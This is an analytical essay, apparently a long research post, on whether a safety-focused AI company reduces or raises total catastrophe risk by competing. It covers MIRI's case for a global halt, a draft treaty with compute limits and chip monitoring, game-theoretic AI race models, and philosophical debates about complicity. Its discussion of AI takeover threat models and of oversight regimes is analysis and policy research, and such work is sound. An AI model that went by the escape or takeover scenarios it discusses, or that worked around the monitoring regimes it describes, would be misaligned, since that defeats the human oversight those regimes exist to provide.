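Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't learn to make superintelligence safe by watching it fail, as people usually do with dangerous technologies. Developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, using tests on weaker systems, and the alignment then has to hold in conditions that nobody has been able to test. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected careful safety manuals for a reactor whose theory was well understood, with AI developers, who have no such theory.

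Some critics doubt that there will be one decisive moment. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. The omission would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which recovery was impossible, but the reviewer sees no sign of one in experience with AI so far. A reader replied that gradual progress doesn't help with the central difficulty, because however slowly developers move from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, they still have to rely on lessons from the earlier failures when they face the fatal ones.

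Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a more limited objection, which a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He says that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from trial and error before that point. This seems right as far as it goes, since earlier experiments can make the critical try easier even if it can't be repeated. How much easier depends on how closely the experiments resemble the critical try, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the resemblance will be poor.

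Christiano's objection suggests that alignment is a matter of degree. If developers can learn from weaker systems, those that test more, wait longer and publish what they find have a better chance of success. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, thinks a takeover would seem about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AI near human level before it became clearly superintelligent.

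That is one person's guess, but it can be compared with Bourgon's. He says he would put the chance of things going very badly at about 75 per cent on some days and about 25 per cent, a third as high, on others. He calls both unacceptable, and says he would be concerned about boarding a plane with a 25 per cent chance of crashing.

### Why MIRI treats careful and careless companies alike

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the suggestion that the good guys should take the lead. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent, and thus not a threat?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they don't think any team using anything like modern methods can build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They credit Anthropic with pioneering voluntary safety commitments, but call its plans vague and complain that it changes its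 commitments when it can't meet them. They think it gets praise because observers are "grading on a curve".

The claim that all developers reach nearly the same end depends on all three premises being true. Kraus's (2025) review of the book for Lawfare is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Suppose someone gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and gives each of the others 80 per cent if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 51 per cent. That is terrifying, but it leaves a 49 per cent chance that catastrophe isn't nearly certain, in which case a developer's care might matter a great deal.

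People at MIRI differ in how sure they are of the premises. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. Bourgon's range of 25 to 75 per cent implies a much better chance of a good outcome. At 25 per cent it would be hard to argue that Anthropic's practices make no difference, although one could still argue that they aren't good enough.

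### What MIRI wants instead

Bourgon accepts a large part of the least-bad defence. He says it wouldn't help much if Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopped alone, because a less cautious company would take the lead. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop every developer at once.

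Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 to show how this could work. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in everyone else. Its main rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and couldn't train at all above 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site. People could keep using existing models.

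The draft's upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. The draft has no exemption for companies with good safety records, so Anthropic would face the same limit as xAI.

Enforcement depends on the specialised chips used to train frontier models. Each model takes thousands of them, and the supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move their chips to a monitored site. Governments could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

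The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include this restriction because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so its developer wouldn't have to tell anyone. Faster progress could make the limits ineffective sooner.

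Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment researchers have a track record of several years and broadly agree on what works, which might take decades. Bourgon calls the agreement a stopgap of perhaps 10 or 20 years and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could prevent superintelligence forever.

Such an agreement would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They think the current path carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also say that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information about large training runs. Amodei considers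 a pause infeasible and undesirable.

If he is right that it is infeasible, MIRI's premises could still be true, but they would give Anthropic less guidance. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a company thinks its rivals force it to go ahead, it should be begging world leaders to end the race.

### Counting up from zero

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has an argument that doesn't need the three premises to be nearly certain. He thinks that building a product that endangers everyone in the world is extremely evil by default, and that to begin to justify it, a company would have to raise the loudest alarm it could and do dozens of other things well. Amodei once told an interviewer on stage that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger agrees that this is impressive compared with an ordinary company that warns the public only when the law requires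 it, but he questions why anyone would use that baseline.

Bensinger thinks Anthropic falls far short of that standard. Amodei gave his number because someone asked for it, and Bensinger points out that Anthropic's home page has no banner warning visitors about the danger and asking them to write to Congress. Amodei later called for slower development in his autumn essays, which are closer to what Bensinger wanted, but he still rejected a halt.

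Bensinger's main historical example is the early support for OpenAI. People at MIRI doubted it, while others defended it because they trusted DeepMind less. Compared with nothing, OpenAI looked like remarkable progress because it was a nonprofit, its leaders spoke openly about existential risk, and it was short of money, which gave donors who cared about safety a chance to gain board seats. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, backed OpenAI, and Bensinger now calls that bet a disaster. He concludes that these donors and their allies are bad at distinguishing a company slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed.

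The OpenAI case shows that "better than the alternative" can be a poor reason to trust a company, especially when the people making the comparison hope to gain influence by supporting it. But one case can't show that Anthropic will go the same way, and Bensinger chose this one knowing how it turned out. Anthropic's founders had also seen OpenAI from the inside and could try to avoid its mistakes.

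The baseline argument survives if alignment is only moderately hard. Suppose Amodei is right that care matters, and a careful developer can cut the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 2. The claim that careful and careless companies reach the same end would then be false, and Anthropic's safety work would be very valuable. But Anthropic would still expose everyone alive to a 2 per cent chance of death. Scher and colleagues note that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. Bensinger likewise writes that everything he said is compatible with Anthropic having a chance of solving alignment. If alignment turned out to be easy, and the risk tiny, the argument would be much weaker.

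This argument doesn't settle whether a company that falls short of a fixed safety standard should quit when others would carry on. The answer depends on how much a safer competitor changes the total risk and on whether having a worse rival is an excuse at all.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, objected to Bensinger's campaign more than to any of MIRI's premises. He thinks people worried about AI should pursue a range of strategies, with some working inside companies and others pressing for a pause. He thinks most are doing this admirably, but that MIRI and a few allies try to sabotage every strategy except their own. He fears that MIRI would spend any support it received on attacking other safety advocates while OpenAI's Sam Altman carried on regardless. He also thinks Anthropic's leaders have said plainly that they are worried, and that they don't call a pause the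 only workable option because they don't believe it is.

Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to say so. He asked how a few critical posts could sabotage anything, and whether they would make a researcher at Anthropic give up safety work. He added that nobody had accused Amodei of sabotage, though Amodei's essay had criticised MIRI's position and dismissed coordination with China. Bensinger had also argued that governments have often banned things less dangerous than superintelligence. When Alexander called this point too glib, Bensinger partly agreed, and said the record suggests that a ban would be hard but perhaps possible.

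A portfolio of strategies makes sense for people who don't know how hard alignment is, as long as the strategies don't undermine each other. Alexander thinks MIRI's criticism undermines the work inside companies, and Bensinger thinks Anthropic's public dismissal of a deal with China undermines the push for a pause. Bensinger asks how criticism could do damage, and one possible answer follows from his own objection that effective altruism supplies Anthropic with talent. If he persuades people, fewer of those who care most about safety will work there. That would be a loss if their work at Anthropic reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping the company build AI.

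## When would a safer competitor lower the total risk?

Whether a careful company does more good than harm by joining the race depends on several quantities that nobody has measured. A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate how they combine.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the outcome depends on how careful the leading company is when superintelligence arrives. Let rₒ be the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads, and rₛ the chance if the safer company leads. Let q be the chance that the safer company leads because it chose to compete. Competing also adds some risk, a, by making AI arrive sooner, and removes some, b, through the company's research, its influence on industry norms and its lobbying.

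If the safer company stays out, the risk is rₒ. If it competes, the risk is rₛ with probability q and rₒ otherwise, plus a and minus b. That comes to rₒ − q(rₒ − rₛ) + a − b, so competing lowers the total risk only if

q(rₒ − rₛ) + b > a

The table shows three cases in which the safer company has a one in three chance of leading.

| Case | Risk if a rival leads (rₒ) | Risk if the safer company leads (rₛ) | Difference | Gain from competing, before a and b |
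|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Near-certain catastrophe | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 0.67 points |
| Low risk | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 2 points |

If b is zero, the last column is also the most risk that acceleration could add before competing did more harm than good. Suppose each month of lost time adds half a percentage point. The safer company could then bring superintelligence forward by up to ten months in the moderate case, four months in the low-risk case and about six weeks in the near-certain one. (A month probably wouldn't cost the same in all three, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.)

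A safety lead lowers the total risk most when that risk is neither near zero nor near certain. Going from 40 to 25 per cent halves the odds of catastrophe, from 2:3 to 1:3, and removes 15 percentage points of risk. Going from 98 to 96 per cent also roughly halves the odds, from 49:1 to 24:1, but removes only 2 points. In the low-risk case, the safer company cuts the risk by more than half, but the risk was only 10 per cent to begin with.

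Someone who fully accepts MIRI's premises belongs in the near-certain row. Acceleration can add at most 2 points to a risk of 98 per cent, but it still matters because it leaves less time for governments to stop everyone, which is MIRI's hope. Say there is a 20 per cent chance of a halt that prevents the catastrophe, and a 98 per cent risk otherwise. The overall risk is then about 78 per cent. If acceleration cuts the chance of a halt to 15 per cent, the overall risk rises by about 5 points, far more than the safer company's two-thirds of a point could offset.

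A safety ranking shows, at best, that rₒ is greater than rₛ. All three rows of the table would produce the same ranking. It doesn't show how much greater rₒ is, which matters just as much, and it contains no information about q, a or b.

The gain also depends on which rival the safer company displaces. If the company that would otherwise have led carried a risk of 30 per cent instead of 40, the gain in the moderate case would drop from 5 points to less than 2. Anthropic scores far above xAI, but that does little to support the defence if Google DeepMind or OpenAI would have led in its place.

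### Whether coming first is enough

Versions of this calculation are common in online arguments about Anthropic. In one, a defender imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds human-level AI first and at 30 per cent if another company does. A critic replied that the employee would have to allow for the chance that Anthropic doesn't come first, and the defender agreed. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of coming first, the expected reduction in risk falls from 15 percentage points to 5.

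The critic also pointed out that coming first doesn't stop others from building the same thing later, and this objection is harder to answer by multiplying probabilities. Suppose every company eventually builds its own superintelligence and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Two rivals that each carry an independent risk of 20 per cent produce a total risk of 36 per cent. Adding a third company with an independent risk of 10 per cent raises the total to 42 per cent, even though that company carries half the risk of either rival.

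The defender answered that the first company could do some good without a permanent monopoly, because it may strongly influence what people first use the technology for and how governments regulate it. This is reasonable, but it moves much of the benefit from q(rₒ − rₛ) to b. The company would then have to show that it can change what its rivals do, not just that it is more careful itself.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

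The break-even condition treats rₒ as fixed, which assumes that rivals would be equally careful whether or not the safer company was in the race. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races in which the presence of a safer company can change how careful its rivals are.

The best-known early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent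 chance of causing a disaster.

Unlike a single cautious planner, a team may also care who wins. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere from 0 to 1, depending on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

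Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that slightly reduces its precautions has a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. At the equilibrium these two effects balance, and each team's level of precaution equals the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1.

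More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take complete precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60 per cent.

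More information also tends to increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks.

Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many opponents. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

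### Adding a careful team

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams have the same motives, so none of them represents the safer company in the least-bad defence. But the equations are simple enough to solve with such a team added. With two ordinary teams, full enmity, a maximum capability of 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, the risk is 50 per cent. The added third team always takes complete precautions, whatever the others do.

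If the two ordinary teams kept their precautions at 0.50, the careful team would win one race in 24, and the risk would fall to about 48 per cent. The break-even condition gives the same result, with q at one in 24 and a difference of 50 points. But the ordinary teams now have another opponent to beat, so each cuts its precautions to about 0.48. The total risk ends up at 49.9 per cent, almost the same as without the perfectly careful team.

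A safer competitor can even raise the total risk. With a maximum capability of 1.5, two ordinary teams produce a risk of 25 per cent. If a perfectly careful third team joined, it would win about 15 per cent of races, but the other two would cut their precautions from 0.75 to 0.64, and the total risk would rise to about 31 per cent. An ordinary third team would have raised it to 50 per cent, so the careful team does much better by the relative standard, but it fails the counterfactual standard because the risk would have been lower if it had stayed out.

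These results depend heavily on assuming full enmity. If the ordinary teams mind losing only half as much, and maximum capability is set at 0.75 so that the risk again starts at 25 per cent, the careful team lowers the risk to about 24 per cent. That reduction is less than half of what the simple sum gives.

In this crude model, teams choose their precautions once, never watch each other and never copy a good idea, so a race to the top can't happen. The model also assumes that safety always costs speed, whereas some safety work makes a product better. Still, it shows that a low rₛ isn't enough, because rₒ can rise in response.

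### Companies that believe they are the safest

A company's belief in its own safety can also change how it behaves. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do mental work at least as well as people. Whoever launches first takes nearly the whole prize. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe.

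Each player compares launching with letting the other launch. A catastrophe would harm it equally either way, so that harm doesn't affect its choice, and the players launch as early as they would if there were no risk of catastrophe. Tan also considers a player that thinks it is safer than its rival. This player gets an additional benefit from launching first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of building an aligned AGI.

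That difference is rₒ − rₛ, the same quantity that justifies competing in the break-even condition. In Tan's model it is also a reason to launch sooner, and the reason gets stronger the worse the player thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose launching costs 10 units and the player believes it has a 75 per cent chance of success. If it thinks its rival is equally safe, it launches once the prize is worth about 13 units. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 60 per cent and the loss from a catastrophe at 40 units, it launches once the prize is worth just over 5.

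The premium depends on what the player believes, which may be wrong. Tan writes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified speeding ahead by a belief in their own superior safety. At most one of them can be right. If all three act on the belief, the race speeds up for everyone, and *a* grows for a reason the safest company shares with the others.

Tan's cancellation depends on the strong assumption that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger because the rival will launch anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

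In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm will stop and wait for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A company might do the most good in this middle range if its rivals trusted it to hold back, although Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same motives and don't study such a company directly.

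Fudenberg and Koh's result on information is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues'. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can't use information to enforce restraint the way firms that keep watching each other can. Real companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setup, but they also use models internally before anyone outside has seen them.

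### When caution spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains the most encouraging result for the defence. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts overall spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

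But caution can spread in this model. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the economists' own policy school, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. Here the safer competitor lowers rₒ, which is what Anthropic hopes a race to the top will do.

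The word "convincingly" matters because a public project can accept falling behind, but a company that needs customers and investors to pay for its next model may not be able to, and its rivals know this. The model also compares a cautious firm with an ordinary firm in the same place. It doesn't measure the effect of adding a firm, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find makes the race riskier. To lower the total risk, Anthropic's caution would therefore have to remove more risk than its presence adds.

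There is a little evidence on how real people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's last move. Neither their general appetite for risk nor the maximum risk in the game (0.6 for some, 0.9 for others) made a significant difference. This suggests that a strong new competitor could make the companies it overtakes less careful, though a laboratory game lacks the staff, regulators and reputations that restrain a real company.

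### Putting numbers on the response

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how large these effects might be. The model covers the period when AI goes from automating the engineering in AI research to outperforming top human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company ruins all of them. Each company ignores most of the danger that its own speed creates for the others.

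| Companies in the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two, both racing | 53% |
| Three, one of which almost stops | 57% |
| Three, all racing | 75% |
| Four or five, all racing | 81% |
| Three, all bound by a common limit on speed | 6% |

Gan assumes the 75 per cent, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures follow from it. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the same figure in 2025 for a transition with almost no safety effort. Other estimates are much lower. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common limit lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

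In the second row of the table, one company cuts the share of its computing power that goes into capability research from 50 to 0.06 per cent. Its two rivals cut their shares too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls by 18 points, from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. This supports Bourgon's view that one company stopping alone wouldn't help much, although an 18-point reduction is not negligible.

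Gan rescales the danger from each company when the number of companies changes, so that the table isolates how competition affects their choices. We therefore can't quite conclude, from comparing the 57 per cent with the 53 per cent for two companies, that even an extremely restrained third company slightly raises the total risk. In a separate calculation without the rescaling, the total risk still rose with each additional company, up to five.

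Gan's model also bears on b. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive for every company and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But in the model, companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. A company that publishes its safety research for everyone to use should probably discount the benefit by roughly this much. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because, in their model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

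In Gan's model, no company is inherently safer than the others, and all of them spend the same share of their computing power on safety, so the model can't show whether Anthropic's practices are worth having. The largest effect in the model comes from a rule that binds every company. The AI Futures Project's scenario has a similar result, where the risk falls from 75 to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and the government caps it.

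That 35-point difference is more than twice the 15-point gap between the safer company and its rival in the moderate case. If a company's lobbying made such a regime 10 percentage points more likely, b would be 3.5 points, more than the company would gain from its own safety lead in either the low-risk or the near-certain case. If its lobbying or reassuring public image made the regime 10 points less likely, the company would add 3.5 points to the risk, which in the moderate case would cancel most of the benefit of being safer.

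## Is it a defence that someone worse would do it?

Even if the break-even condition holds, so that a safer company lowers the total risk by competing, the company could still be wrong to build the technology. Similarly, it might be wrong to join a violent gang to make it less violent. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since at least the 1970s.

The least-bad defence depends on the claim that someone worse would otherwise do the harmful thing, so taking part makes things better. This differs from the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, which implies that taking part changes nothing.

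### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man called George in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal (details from the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*).

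A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, seems bound to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this way of deciding was inadequate. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that he believed people have projects and commitments of their own, and George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of them. If George has to give it up whenever doing so would produce better results, he loses what Williams called his integrity.

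The example makes a good case that a keener rival doesn't settle what George should do. It doesn't show that he must refuse, or how much harm to other people his integrity could justify.

George also differs from Anthropic because he would do good by being a reluctant chemist who slows the laboratory down. Anthropic tries to build the best models, so it has to claim that its product is less dangerous. To be in the same position, George would have to promise to develop the weapons as fast as his rival but store them more safely.

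### What a refusal can change

A similar scientist appears in the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). Glover thinks "someone else will" excuses too much, because someone would always come forward to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he also thinks that anyone who cares mainly about results will find the excuse hard to refute.

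People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Glover doesn't think this helps, because the answer depends on how you describe the action. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if scientists took such jobs only when an equally able colleague would otherwise do so, the result would be no worse than if they all refused and the colleagues accepted. Following a test that ignores what others will do can also be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone and its enemies destroy it.

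Glover finds it more promising to look at the side effects. The scientist who turns down weapons work could do something useful instead, whereas the other candidates probably aren't choosing jobs by their usefulness to society. His refusal might influence colleagues, and he could campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to keep up a pretence that might damage the rest of his life. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover's view is that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that many actions make more difference than they seem to.

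These effects vary from person to person. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. Similarly, a respected company that starts building frontier AI could make the work seem more acceptable, and leaving could make it seem less so. But Glover admits that it is often impossible to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

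Small contributions to a harm matter too. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if several companies each bring dangerous AI forward by an amount too small to notice, none of them can count its own share as zero.

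### Keeping one's hands clean

Some people would refuse weapons work whatever the side effects. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. On this view of complicity, people are answerable for what they take part in as well as for how things turn out.

Glover's main objection is that others may suffer when someone refuses in order to keep his own hands clean. He uses another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that he should. Glover imagines the traveller refusing because he has read Williams and wants to preserve his integrity, and nineteen people die who could have been saved. Glover suggests that we admire people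 who refuse to take part in evil, and then too easily assume that they chose correctly.

The objection is strong only if refusing would lead to more deaths. If Anthropic increases the total risk, a consequentialist and a believer in clean hands will both tell it to stop, and they disagree only if it reduces the risk.

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander looks for a rule that could decide such cases. A deontological bar is a rule against some kind of action that holds even when breaking it seems likely to do good. He mentions an online poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could be 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. His best attempt at a rule is that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others break the norm so thoroughly that anyone who keeps it is bound to lose. This allows Ukraine to have an army,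 but it doesn't allow a blogger to spread misinformation just because other bloggers do.

Alexander thinks the norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, so he doesn't believe people who back the most responsible company cross a line. But he notices that his rule would also permit the slightly gentler camp guard, which is a serious problem for it. The comparison with Ukraine is also doubtful, because an army protects Ukrainians from an invader, but a frontier AI company protects people from its rivals only if it lowers the total risk, which is in dispute.

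A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, adds that such a rule binds only people who think the company they support is fairly likely to cause great harm. Those who don't think so are mistaken about the facts rather than guilty of breaking a moral rule. This excuses some people in the industry, but Anthropic's staff can't easily claim to be unaware of the danger. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic engineer, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

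They can still believe that Anthropic makes this less likely. One employee who works on making its models more capable wrote online that the work reduces existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it is a horrible mistake at about 25 per cent. It is hard to say whether someone with that belief breaks the rule, because the rule doesn't specify how likely the harm must seem.

### The argument over a line in the sand

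The fullest debate about Anthropic along these lines took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin appealed to professional ethics, writing that people shouldn't keep releasing the most advanced models when their own colleagues and chief executive put the chance of human extinction in double digits. Much of the discussion that followed was between Ben Pace, an administrator of the forum, and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

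Pace argues that it is wrong to race towards an event likely to cause extinction, even if joining the race seems to improve the odds. He accepts that results are what ultimately matter. But people can't work out all the consequences of their actions, so he thinks they make better decisions if they treat some actions as forbidden. Suppose an assassin plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. Pace thinks a court should still convict you of murder if you do.

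Pace also suggests imagining a disaster and asking which line people would then wish they had drawn. He thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, might regret particular deals, when the clear mistake was taking customers' deposits. On this reasoning, if AI killed everyone, the obvious line would have been not to compete to build it.

Nanda replied that ordinary morality allows exceptions and that this should be one. If a terrible outcome may happen anyway, he thinks it can be right to do something that makes it less likely overall, even if the action adds some new risk. A person would have to allow for their own bias and overconfidence before deciding that they were in this position. He said a company would be highly reckless to continue if it were the only one that could cause extinction, because it could remove the risk altogether by stopping, whereas Anthropic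 can't.

Nanda wasn't sure that Anthropic does more good than harm, and disagreed with some of its policy positions. He was defending the possibility that a company could gain influence and use it to secure good norms and regulations. Pace compared this to founding a third genocidal political party, with wiser leaders, in a country that already had two. Nanda said he would be comfortable with someone founding such a party if it made genocide less likely.

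They came closer to agreement when Pace described what a company might do to make its position morally murky instead of plainly wrong. It could tell the public, loudly and often, that it was building a potential doomsday machine and that governments should shut down the whole industry, and lobby hard for a shutdown. Another participant compared this to asking for consent. Nanda was happy to hold Anthropic to the standard of acting in ways that would make the world much better if every company did the same. But Pace still wanted a rule that didn't depend on a company's own estimate of the consequences.

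### When the victim may die anyway

Nanda's main objection to the murder analogy was that a person usually lives if you don't kill them, whereas humanity may die even if Anthropic stops. Pace answered that if several people plan to kill Bob, you still aren't permitted to try to kill him by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

Pace is right that having other enemies who want Bob dead doesn't excuse the person who murders him. But a murderer intends the death, and nobody at Anthropic is trying to cause extinction. A closer comparison is a dangerous rescue, such as Nanda's example of a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a patient with a fatal illness. Pace pointed out that surgeons aren't allowed to operate without the patient's consent, even when the operation is worth the risk.

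Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die otherwise. This doesn't help Anthropic much, because the public, unlike the patient, can object. Nanda had practical doubts about asking for consent, since governments often fail to express what their citizens would want if they were well informed. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't give a company permission to decide for everyone.

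One of Samin's readers thought that most people would riot if they understood the danger, even if they were told that other companies were already taking the same risk. Another asked why there had been no such riots against the makers of nuclear weapons. Nobody can know how people would react, but both comments are about whether the public would accept the excuse, and a company can't settle that by calculating that it has lowered the risk.

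Another participant offered a sillier example, in which three hitmen are after you and a friend hires a fourth with terrible aim, hoping that his first shots will scare the others away. Someone replied that the friend should go to the police, especially since, in the AI version, the friend could also make a fortune. That is a good reason not to let the friend be the only judge of whether the plan will work, though it doesn't prove that the plan is bad.

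### Whether "someone else will" is true

Anthropic can say that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on without it, and each of them can say the same about the other two. All three claims may be true, but partly because each company acts on its own claim. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which many people together cause a bad result even though no one person's action seems to make a difference.

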